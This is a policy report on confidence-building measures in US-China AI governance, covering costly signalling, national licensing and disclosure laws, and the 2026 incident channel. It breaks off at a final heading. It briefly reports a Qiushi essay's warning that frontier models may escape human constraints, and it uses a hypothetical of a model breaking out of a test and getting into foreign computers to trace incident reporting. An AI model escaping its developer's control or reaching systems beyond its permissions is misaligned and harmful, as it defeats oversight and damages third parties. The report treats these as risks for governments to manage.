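# Confidence-building measures in international AI governance and the national rules that could support them

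## What confidence-building measures are and why states want them for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary, usually non-binding step that reduces states' uncertainty about each other's intentions or actions. Governments have used CBMs since the Cold War, mostly to keep their armed forces from starting a war by mistake. For example, a government might announce a large military exercise three weeks ahead and invite a rival's officers to watch it. The exercise still goes ahead and neither side gives up any weapons, but the rival has less reason to fear that it is cover for an attack.

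Researchers and diplomats now propose similar steps for artificial intelligence. In September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the standard account. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must protect itself, and one side's precautions prompt precautions by the other. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum described a British line to the region of Seistan as a defensive gain for Britain, and a Russian line there as an offensive gain for Russia. If both countries built lines,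 both would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. Jervis noted that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility of neither side building.

Jervis modelled the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. States are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. They are also more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, when mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also easier when defenders have the advantage over attackers and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one.

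It can be hard to tell from outside whether a state is developing AI for defence or attack. Suppose a government that fears cyberattacks builds a large data centre and trains a model to find flaws in its own software so that engineers can repair them. The same model could find flaws in a rival's software. The rival can see the data centre but can't tell which use the government intends, so it builds one of its own. The first government then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

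Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if they believe powerful AI would shift the balance of power sharply towards the United States, even if such a shift turns out to be technically impossible.

Suspicion between rivals can also weaken safety testing. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that a military that suspects its rival of rushing an AI system into service will feel pressure to cut its own testing short. The rival reasons the same way, and both field poorly tested systems. Horowitz and Scharre called this a "race to the bottom" on safety and distinguished it from an arms race because it requires no unusual growth in spending or arsenals. They suggested that similar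 pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

A confidence-building measure can change what each side expects the other to do, which is one of Jervis's conditions for cooperation. It cannot change geography or make an offensive technology defensive.

### From the hotline to Helsinki

The first well-known CBM, the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, took nearly a decade to establish. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, traces it to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. Experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the subject but recessed without conclusive results. By the summer of 1962, both superpowers had included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties, but the Soviet Union would not separate such measures from the rest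 of its disarmament programme.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Two months later, American negotiators proposed a set of measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time. One of these, a direct link between Washington and Moscow, no longer had to wait for general disarmament, and on 20 June 1963 the governments signed an agreement to establish it.

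The direct link between Washington and Moscow was a telegraph circuit with a radio backup. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) made each government responsible for the arrangements on its own territory. Each had to keep the link working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again in the 1973 war and modernised it several times.

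In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules against dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and established regular meetings to discuss problems.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language in 1975, at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki. Thirty-five states from inside and outside the two Cold War blocs took part. They worried that a large military exercise could be the start of a surprise attack, according to the OSCE, the conference's successor organisation. In the *Helsinki Final Act*, they agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops, and to state its purpose, the forces engaged, the area and the expected dates. They also agreed to invite observers, though the host would decide how many and on what conditions.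 The Act states that prior notification "rests upon a voluntary basis".

In a paper now at the Ford Library, American officials of the time called the two measures "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them. The Stockholm Document of 1986 later made some measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections.

Outside Europe the record is mixed. India and China had several CBMs for their disputed border, but their troops still clashed there in 2020. CNAS says those agreements probably still lowered the death toll, because both sides mostly followed a norm against using firearms. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued after both. CBMs depend on a shared interest in avoiding accidents and cannot create that interest.

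### The usual kinds, and what a CBM is not

Writers on the subject sort CBMs in different ways, but five kinds recur:

- **Communication.** Governments set up a line or name a contact point so that they can reach each other quickly. The 1963 hotline is the model.
- **Information exchange.** Governments tell each other about their forces, budgets, policies or laws. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, are meant to submit forms on their laboratories, vaccine plants and relevant legislation.
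- **Notification.** A government warns others of a particular event, such as a large exercise or a planned space launch.
- **Observation.** Outsiders watch an activity or visit a site, as the Helsinki observers did.
- **Restraint.** A government limits or avoids conduct that others would find threatening. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did this for warships.

Puscas's 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, groups such measures more broadly into actions to take and actions to avoid. In large multilateral talks, states have agreed to restraint less often than to the other kinds of measures. Restraint has been more successful between two rivals or within one region.

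CBMs are easy to confuse with arms control, which CNAS defines as agreements to forgo developing, making, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A CBM usually deals with what others know about weapons rather than restricting them, although restraint measures come close to arms control.

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding in international law. Most CBMs carry only a political obligation, but governments have still reacted sternly when others abandoned long-standing voluntary practices. Some agreements that are widely called CBMs are more formal. For example, the hotline memorandum "entered into force" on the day of signature, and the U.S. Department of State lists its 1984 expansion among the country's treaties and agreements.

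Verification means that another party checks whether a state or company is doing what it promised. Many CBMs do not include it, though some do. Even when a CBM allows observers, they can verify little if the host decides what they see.

The loose form of CBMs has drawbacks. Puscas (2022), in an earlier paper of the same title, lists selective implementation, deception and changes of course after a shift in domestic politics. States also disagree about how CBMs relate to binding agreements. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, have insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding agreement. The United Kingdom has replied that a binding agreement could not replace CBMs and would need them to function. Some advocates of strict controls treat confidence-building as a step towards a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature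 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, places transparency and voluntary commitments early in its plan, so that rivals do not mistake rapid AI progress for imminent aggression. Negotiations to ban the largest training runs come later.

### How the idea reached AI

The CNAS paper appeared in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and dealt with military systems. Horowitz and Scharre offered their proposals as ideas for study. Some were broad, such as talks between armed forces or between academics outside government (called "Track II" dialogues). To address unreliable technology, they suggested that governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. For nuclear weapons, they considered a promise to keep humans in control of every launch decision.

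Horowitz and Scharre's most developed proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval rules. Rules about how a drone behaves near a border are easier to check than rules about its software, because outsiders can see the behaviour but cannot read the code. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledged one drawback of sharing good testing practice. A rival that tests its AI better will have fewer accidents but also better weapons, so a government has to decide whether it fears the accidents or the better weapons more.

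By 2023 attention had moved to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures that came out of the workshop and the difficulties they would face.

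| Proposed measure | What it involves | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Rival governments clarify who or what caused an event | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Companies or states report failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Developers publish a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders often cannot check the contents |
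| Content provenance and watermarks | Labels show that AI made an image or text | Skilled users can remove or fake some labels |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Experts probe models for dangerous abilities, or rehearse a crisis | Low trust makes even simulations hard to organise |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Developers pool tests and examples of requests that models should refuse | Laws on weapons information limit what they can share |

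The hotline problem had come up only months earlier, in February 2023, when China's military declined a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

Shoker and colleagues still preferred CBMs to treaties for a technology that changes so fast. Fewer parties need to bargain, governments risk less credibility, and they can revise or drop a measure that no longer fits. They also thought rivals might share some work that makes models safer while keeping private the advances that make them more capable. The CNAS point about testing is a reason for caution, since a more reliable system is often more useful.

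At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from every UN regional group and presented ten possible measures. It asked them to score the options for carrying out these measures from 1 to 4, separately for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas treats the results as illustrative because a larger group might have answered differently.

The two options for promoting national AI strategies, a step that each country can take alone, scored highest for acceptability, at 3.6 and 3.7, but only 3.2 and 3.3 for impact. Agreeing on principles for particular high-risk uses of AI scored lower for acceptability (3.2) than for impact (3.6). Talks between armed forces scored well on both. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI scored worst, at 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas suggests that delegates feared duplicated work and more meetings than small delegations could staff.

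Delegates saw value in starting work on CBMs before anyone regulates AI. Some worried that AI has no agreed definition, but others answered that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. Delegates also suggested incident reporting, or some way of signalling that a system had behaved unexpectedly. One view was that the process would have to include industry.

### Governments can only share what they know

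Governments that promised at Helsinki to announce their military exercises commanded the troops involved, so they knew how many there were and when they would move, and could cancel the exercises. Governments seldom know as much about AI or have as much control over it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. When one of the most capable models does something dangerous inside a company's data centre, the company's staff may be the only people who know.

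Shoker and colleagues reported the same concern from their workshop, that policymakers may struggle to reassure other countries if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. Puscas describes a precedent in biology, where states that were short of time or whose agencies failed to coordinate have filed incorrect forms under the Biological Weapons Convention without intending to cheat. Some may report no major change while their biotechnology companies make large advances. A suspicious reader can mistake such an error for a lie, and the measure then reduces confidence.

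National law is the obvious place to look for a remedy, but CBMs and national AI law have mostly developed separately. Shoker and colleagues distinguished CBMs, which deal with relations between states, from AI regulation, which they said governs relations between companies and consumers. They also noted that lawmakers and companies were already developing some of the workshop's measures as consumer protections. Puscas argued that a national strategy may reassure other states a little, but does not open a line of communication to an adversary or settle how governments would handle an incident.

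A government must be told about an AI incident before it can warn a rival, and it needs the power to stop its companies from doing something before it can promise that they won't. Can a country's own AI rules give its government that knowledge and power in a form that a rival would believe?

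## How a national rule can change what another government believes

A national AI rule can change what a rival government believes in three ways:

- **It can inform.** The rule produces facts that outsiders can see, such as a public register of models or a published account of an accident.
- **It can commit.** The rule makes it costly for the government to go back. A minister can drop a policy in an afternoon, but repealing a statute usually takes a vote and a public argument.
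- **It can give capacity.** The rule lets the government find out what its companies are doing and stop them.

A single law can inform other governments, commit the government that passes it, and give that government the capacity to act. Suppose a country requires companies to get a licence before they train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of the time. Other countries can learn from the published licensing decisions. The law commits the government because the licensing office would be hard to dismantle, and it gives the government the capacity to stop a company from training a model by refusing it a licence.

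A government's capacity to control AI companies can also alarm a rival. A government that can halt a company's training run may also be able to turn the company's work towards weapons. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as part of American state power. Someone with that view could see an American licensing law as a way to mobilise companies for the state. Capacity therefore reassures a rival only if the rival can also see how the government uses it.

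### Four kinds of cost

A government that plans to race on AI has good reason to deny it, so its rivals discount such denials. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but a leader who planned to race could have said the same. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

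A costly signal is an action that a government would be less likely to take if it did not mean what the action implies. Fearon (1997) distinguished two types in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders "tie hands" when they expose themselves to a penalty, such as punishment by voters, that they will suffer only if they break their word. They "sink costs" when they spend money at the start that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops.

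*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes these types by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the government does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, of which Fearon had described two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, the construction is a sunk cost and the decades of upkeep are an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government pays for them now and recovers part of the cost only if it fights, so building them makes a threat of war more believable. President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis had a similar effect.

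In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI. The last column below shows how they apply to the licensing law.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's example for AI | In a licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Lawsuits and lost votes if it stops enforcing |
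| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, or a large testing facility | Setting up the licensing office |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | Inspectors' salaries |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that people can interpret | Test equipment that is useful only while the law stands |

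CSET lists licensing under sunk costs, but the table shows that a licensing law can combine all four types. Quek found that most real signals between states also mix types.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a convincing signal has to be burdensome for a government that is bluffing, whatever burden it places on an honest one. High expense alone is therefore not enough. The best law for this purpose is one that a government racing to develop AI would strongly oppose but a cautious government would hardly mind.

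Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs would do little to show that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would accept the same costs and wait. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its commitment. Even this might fail, because powerful AI could make a country so much richer that sums that look enormous today would seem trivial to it.

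### A worked example

Government A does not know whether Government B is cautious about AI or is racing to build the most powerful systems it can. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is cautious. B then passes a law requiring its companies to publish their safety policies. A estimates that a cautious B would have an 80% chance of passing this law and a racing B a 50% chance.

Imagine 100 countries that look like B from the outside. Forty are cautious, and 32 of those pass the law. Sixty are racing, and 30 of those pass it. Of the 62 countries with the law, 32 are cautious, so A's belief should rise from 40% to 52%:

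(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.52

Suppose instead that B passes the licensing law, and that its regulator can stop a company from training a model. A cautious B would again pass the law with probability 0.8, but a racing B would pass it with probability only 0.1. This time 32 cautious countries and six racing ones have the law, so A's belief that B is cautious rises to 84%.

Whether A changes its conduct depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose that a cautious B restrains itself, a racing B doesn't, and A's payoffs are as follows.

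| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose government A's payoff is 4 if both it and government B hold back, 3 if only B holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only A holds back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is the better choice for A only when *p* is above two-thirds.

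| | A's belief that B is cautious | Expected payoff from restraint | Expected payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| After the disclosure law | 52% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| After the licensing law | 84% | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The disclosure law makes A think better of B, but A goes on racing. Only the licensing law changes what A does.

The law can raise A's belief from 40% to the threshold only if a cautious government is at least three times as likely as a racing one to pass it. If A had started at 10%, a cautious government would have to be at least 18 times as likely. A would also need less evidence if wrongly trusting B did less harm. For example, if A's payoff for holding back against a racing B were 1 instead of 0, perhaps because A could catch up quickly, the threshold would fall to 50% and the disclosure law would be enough.

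Failing to pass a law can also be a signal. If A is waiting for B to pass the licensing law and B doesn't, A's belief that B is cautious falls to 13%. A can therefore mistake a cautious government with a deadlocked legislature for a racing one.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats the racing government's 0.1 as fixed. In practice, a racing B that knows A's threshold might pass the licensing law to get A to hold back. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model of this problem, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests. Two players deal with each other twice, the second time over something more important. A hostile player will cooperate to win trust and cheat later if the first-round stakes are too low, and a well-meaning player will be afraid to cooperate if they are too high. Only well-meaning players cooperate when the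 stakes are in a range between these extremes, so cooperation there shows good intentions. In Kydd's model this range exists however little the players trust each other at the start, although lower trust calls for smaller first steps.

A rule on labelling chatbot output would probably reveal little about the government that adopted it, since even a government racing to develop AI would lose almost nothing by adopting it. A ban on all frontier training would be too dangerous for a cautious government to adopt alone. Disclosure, testing and licensing rules lie between these two, and they reveal more about a government the more they slow its country's most advanced work.

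A must also be able to see whether B enforces its law. If B's regulator can quietly approve every application, the licensing law barely constrains a racing B. Suppose the chance that a racing B would pass it therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A's belief then reaches only 52%, and the licensing law is no stronger as evidence than the disclosure law. Even if A can see B enforcing the law, it learns nothing about companies or data centres it doesn't know exist. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

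A cautious government may also stop being cautious. Suppose the licensing law has made A 84% confident that B is cautious, but A sees a one-in-four chance that a cautious B will start racing before the most dangerous systems arrive. The chance that B will be cautious when they arrive is then only 63%, and A races after all. Patell and Guest call this possibility of change the "type shift" problem. It can happen because a government's leaders are replaced or because they change their minds, and a government on the verge of overwhelming power may be especially likely to change its mind.

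A rival may learn little about a government's intentions abroad from a law passed for domestic reasons. If voters want protection from AI fraud, for example, cautious and racing governments may both provide it. But such a law may still commit a government more firmly than a diplomatic promise would, because people who rely on it have their own reasons to resist its repeal, whatever they think of the rival. Yoder notes that a hawkish public, by contrast, is unlikely to punish its leaders for breaking a conciliatory promise to a rival. Experiments have found that the public punishes leaders less for breaking such promises than for backing down from threats, or does not punish them at all. However, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which Patell and Guest cite, suggests that the risk of punishment can make assurances credible.

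### Do costly signals change people's minds?

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

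| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and strongly tying one's hands made the threat more believable. With installment costs, the difference between no cost and high cost was not statistically significant. Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made the threat more believable when they were low. If the same holds for AI, a token law may add no more to a government's credibility than a speech.

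The participants in this experiment were ordinary Americans judging a threat. Quek mentions a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which very senior elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. That is some reason to think the results also apply to officials, though again only when they are judging threats.

Reassurance seems to be harder. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that participants believed another country was hostile when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not believe it was conciliatory even when it removed a large part. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found that people tend to accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't. In the worked example, A updates its belief by the same rule whichever way the evidence points,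 but these experiments suggest that real people don't.

Yoder and Haynes came closest to testing the worked example. They had people play Kydd's two-round game in a laboratory, with payoffs that made some players well-meaning and others hostile. As Kydd predicted, well-meaning players recognised each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and many well-meaning pairs still competed needlessly. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, which it need not do in Kydd's model. A believable law should therefore help, but probably by less than the jump from 40% to 84% suggests.

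Beliefs about a rival affect what the public wants its own government to build. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults from April and May 2025. Support for the United States building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% when respondents were told to suppose another country was working on them. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. The survey did not test whether evidence of a rival's restraint would bring support back down.

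### Chinese AI rules as a signal

China has no single national AI law, but its government says one is coming. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. China also plans laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation"). The justice minister had already promised faster research on AI legislation earlier in the year.

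So far this is an announcement, which a government racing to develop AI could also make. Its value as a signal will depend on whether the law covers how companies develop frontier models internally and on who can see it enforced.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A government racing to develop AI could easily accept both provisions, because they govern what citizens see and don't restrict internal research. American officials should therefore not take such rules as evidence of caution about frontier AI. The rules are better evidence that the government can direct its AI companies, since a government that can make companies control what chatbots say can probably make them do other things.

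American officials also have to decide how much of China's cooperation comes from weakness. Yoder writes that China mostly worked within American-led institutions in the early 2000s. Some observers pointed out that even a China hostile to those institutions would have done so, to avoid containment while its economy grew. The same doubt applies to AI, because as long as China trails in frontier models, it has an interest in rules that slow the leader, whether or not it fears the technology. A published decision to delay or fine one of its own leading AI companies over weak safety testing would be more convincing evidence that it does, because a government racing to lead in AI would not want to hold back its best company.

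In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay called for red lines, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?").

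According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Other evidence is consistent with the essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes a warning in a Chinese government safety framework that AI development may begin to accelerate itself.

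This makes it more likely that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show that they would give up speed to prevent it. The essay proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Those projects may be worthwhile, but Kydd's model suggests that Washington would learn little from them about China's approach to frontier AI, because even a government racing to develop it would willingly cooperate on disaster relief.

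### American law as China sees it

American rules are easier to track from abroad than Chinese ones. Bills, court filings and most agency decisions are public, so a Chinese official can usually find out what a law requires and whether anyone enforces it. The official will have more trouble judging why the law was passed and whether it will last.

Without naming the United States, the *Qiushi* essay accuses "certain countries" of stretching national security to cover AI, repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs that push a single set of values. It blames these policies for falling trust between the major powers and for stalled cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. CSET had warned in 2023 that American signals about "democratic AI" could alienate partners who don't share those principles and expose the United States to charges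 of hypocrisy. The United States meant those signals to show its commitment to civil liberties, but the essay interprets such messages as a way to exclude other countries.

The Chinese government has been suspicious of safety arguments too. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke wrote in October that it had dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. An American rule that mainly restricts foreigners will strengthen that suspicion, even if officials sincerely wrote it for safety. A rule that slows American companies is harder to dismiss as an attempt to hold China back, because the United States gives up some of its own lead.

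The American system is poor at making policies last. The US government has already reversed course on exports of chips and models, and Chinese officials have little reason to assume that the next president will keep the current one's policies. A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order because Congress has to vote to repeal it, but a later administration can still cut the regulator's budget or decline to bring cases. In the worked example, a one-in-four chance of reversal was enough to undo the effect of the licensing law.

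Some rules would be useful to a rival even if it resolved none of these doubts. The *Qiushi* essay complains that countries have no common standard for which AI flaws to report, how serious a flaw must be, or when to disclose it. It says that in 2026 the same flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that poor information-sharing and conflicting rules delayed the response. An engineer in Beijing who receives a warning about such a flaw can check it on a local copy of the model, whatever the American government's intentions.

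## Government warning channels and the incident-reporting laws behind them

An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but each has published only about a sentence on it. Its usefulness will depend largely on what domestic law requires AI companies to report.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

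At their Beijing summit in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met once before, in Geneva in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called that meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

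Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the next talks would be the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, noted that China's state news agency reported only that the two had discussed AI.

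Trump and Xi endorsed the channel a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
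|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text keeps the usual term. Four days after the visit, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new name, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since the American government now uses "SI" to mean AI in general, the two texts probably cover the same technology. Neither text defines an incident, which is a larger problem than the difference in names.

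China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two armed forces are to conclude "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but some events could fall under both. For example, if one country's AI-controlled naval drone strayed into the other's waters, officials would have to know which line to use.

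### What remains unsettled

In a speech on 10 November, before that month's exchange, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, went into more detail in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). It proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It also called for more countries to take part, which is close to the official Chinese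 position. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since. On 8 October, a reporter asked another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao referred the reporter to the Chinese authorities in charge. Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that conversation may have been the promised exchange. If officials also held a working session, neither government appears to have published its results.

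After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not describe any progress on the incident channel in his remarks reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

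The public doesn't know who will staff the channel, what will trigger an alert, or what the other side should do when it receives one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the question of triggers the morning after the White House published its text, and neither government has answered it.

The choice of staff matters because Bessent's department, which negotiated the channel, specializes in economic policy such as tariffs and sanctions, while someone on the line will have to judge whether a model has escaped its developer's control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

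### How a warning would travel

Suppose that a model at a company in San Francisco breaks out of a test and gets into computers in Shanghai. A warning to Beijing would go through six steps:

1. **The company notices.** Its monitoring software flags odd behaviour, or an engineer finds it in the logs.
2. **The company classifies it.** Its lawyers and safety staff decide whether the law requires a report.
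3. **The company reports it.** In California the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
4. **The state tells Washington.** California's law allows the office to pass the report to the federal government but does not require it.
5. **Washington decides.** Federal officials check the report, decide whether to warn China and remove anything they want to keep secret.
6. **Beijing acts.** Chinese officials check the warning and pass it to the people who run the affected computers.

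The law sets a deadline only for the third step. If the company took the full 15 days that California allows, the state took two more to forward the report, and federal officials took three to agree on a message, the warning would reach Beijing on day 20. The company could telephone Washington on the first day, and in a bad enough case it probably would. But the warning would then depend on the company's judgement when it had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

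The United States has no federal reporting law written for frontier AI, so the American side of an agreement between two national governments currently depends on state law. A Chinese warning would pass through fewer offices. Chinese companies report cyber incidents to provincial branches of the national internet regulator, which must send serious cases to Beijing within an hour. These rules make it easier for the Chinese government to learn what has happened, but they do not require it to tell anyone else.

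Yuyuan Tantian quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. A state can require better reports but cannot run a channel between two national governments. California would probably help most by making step four automatic for incidents that might affect another country.

### What the laws count as an incident

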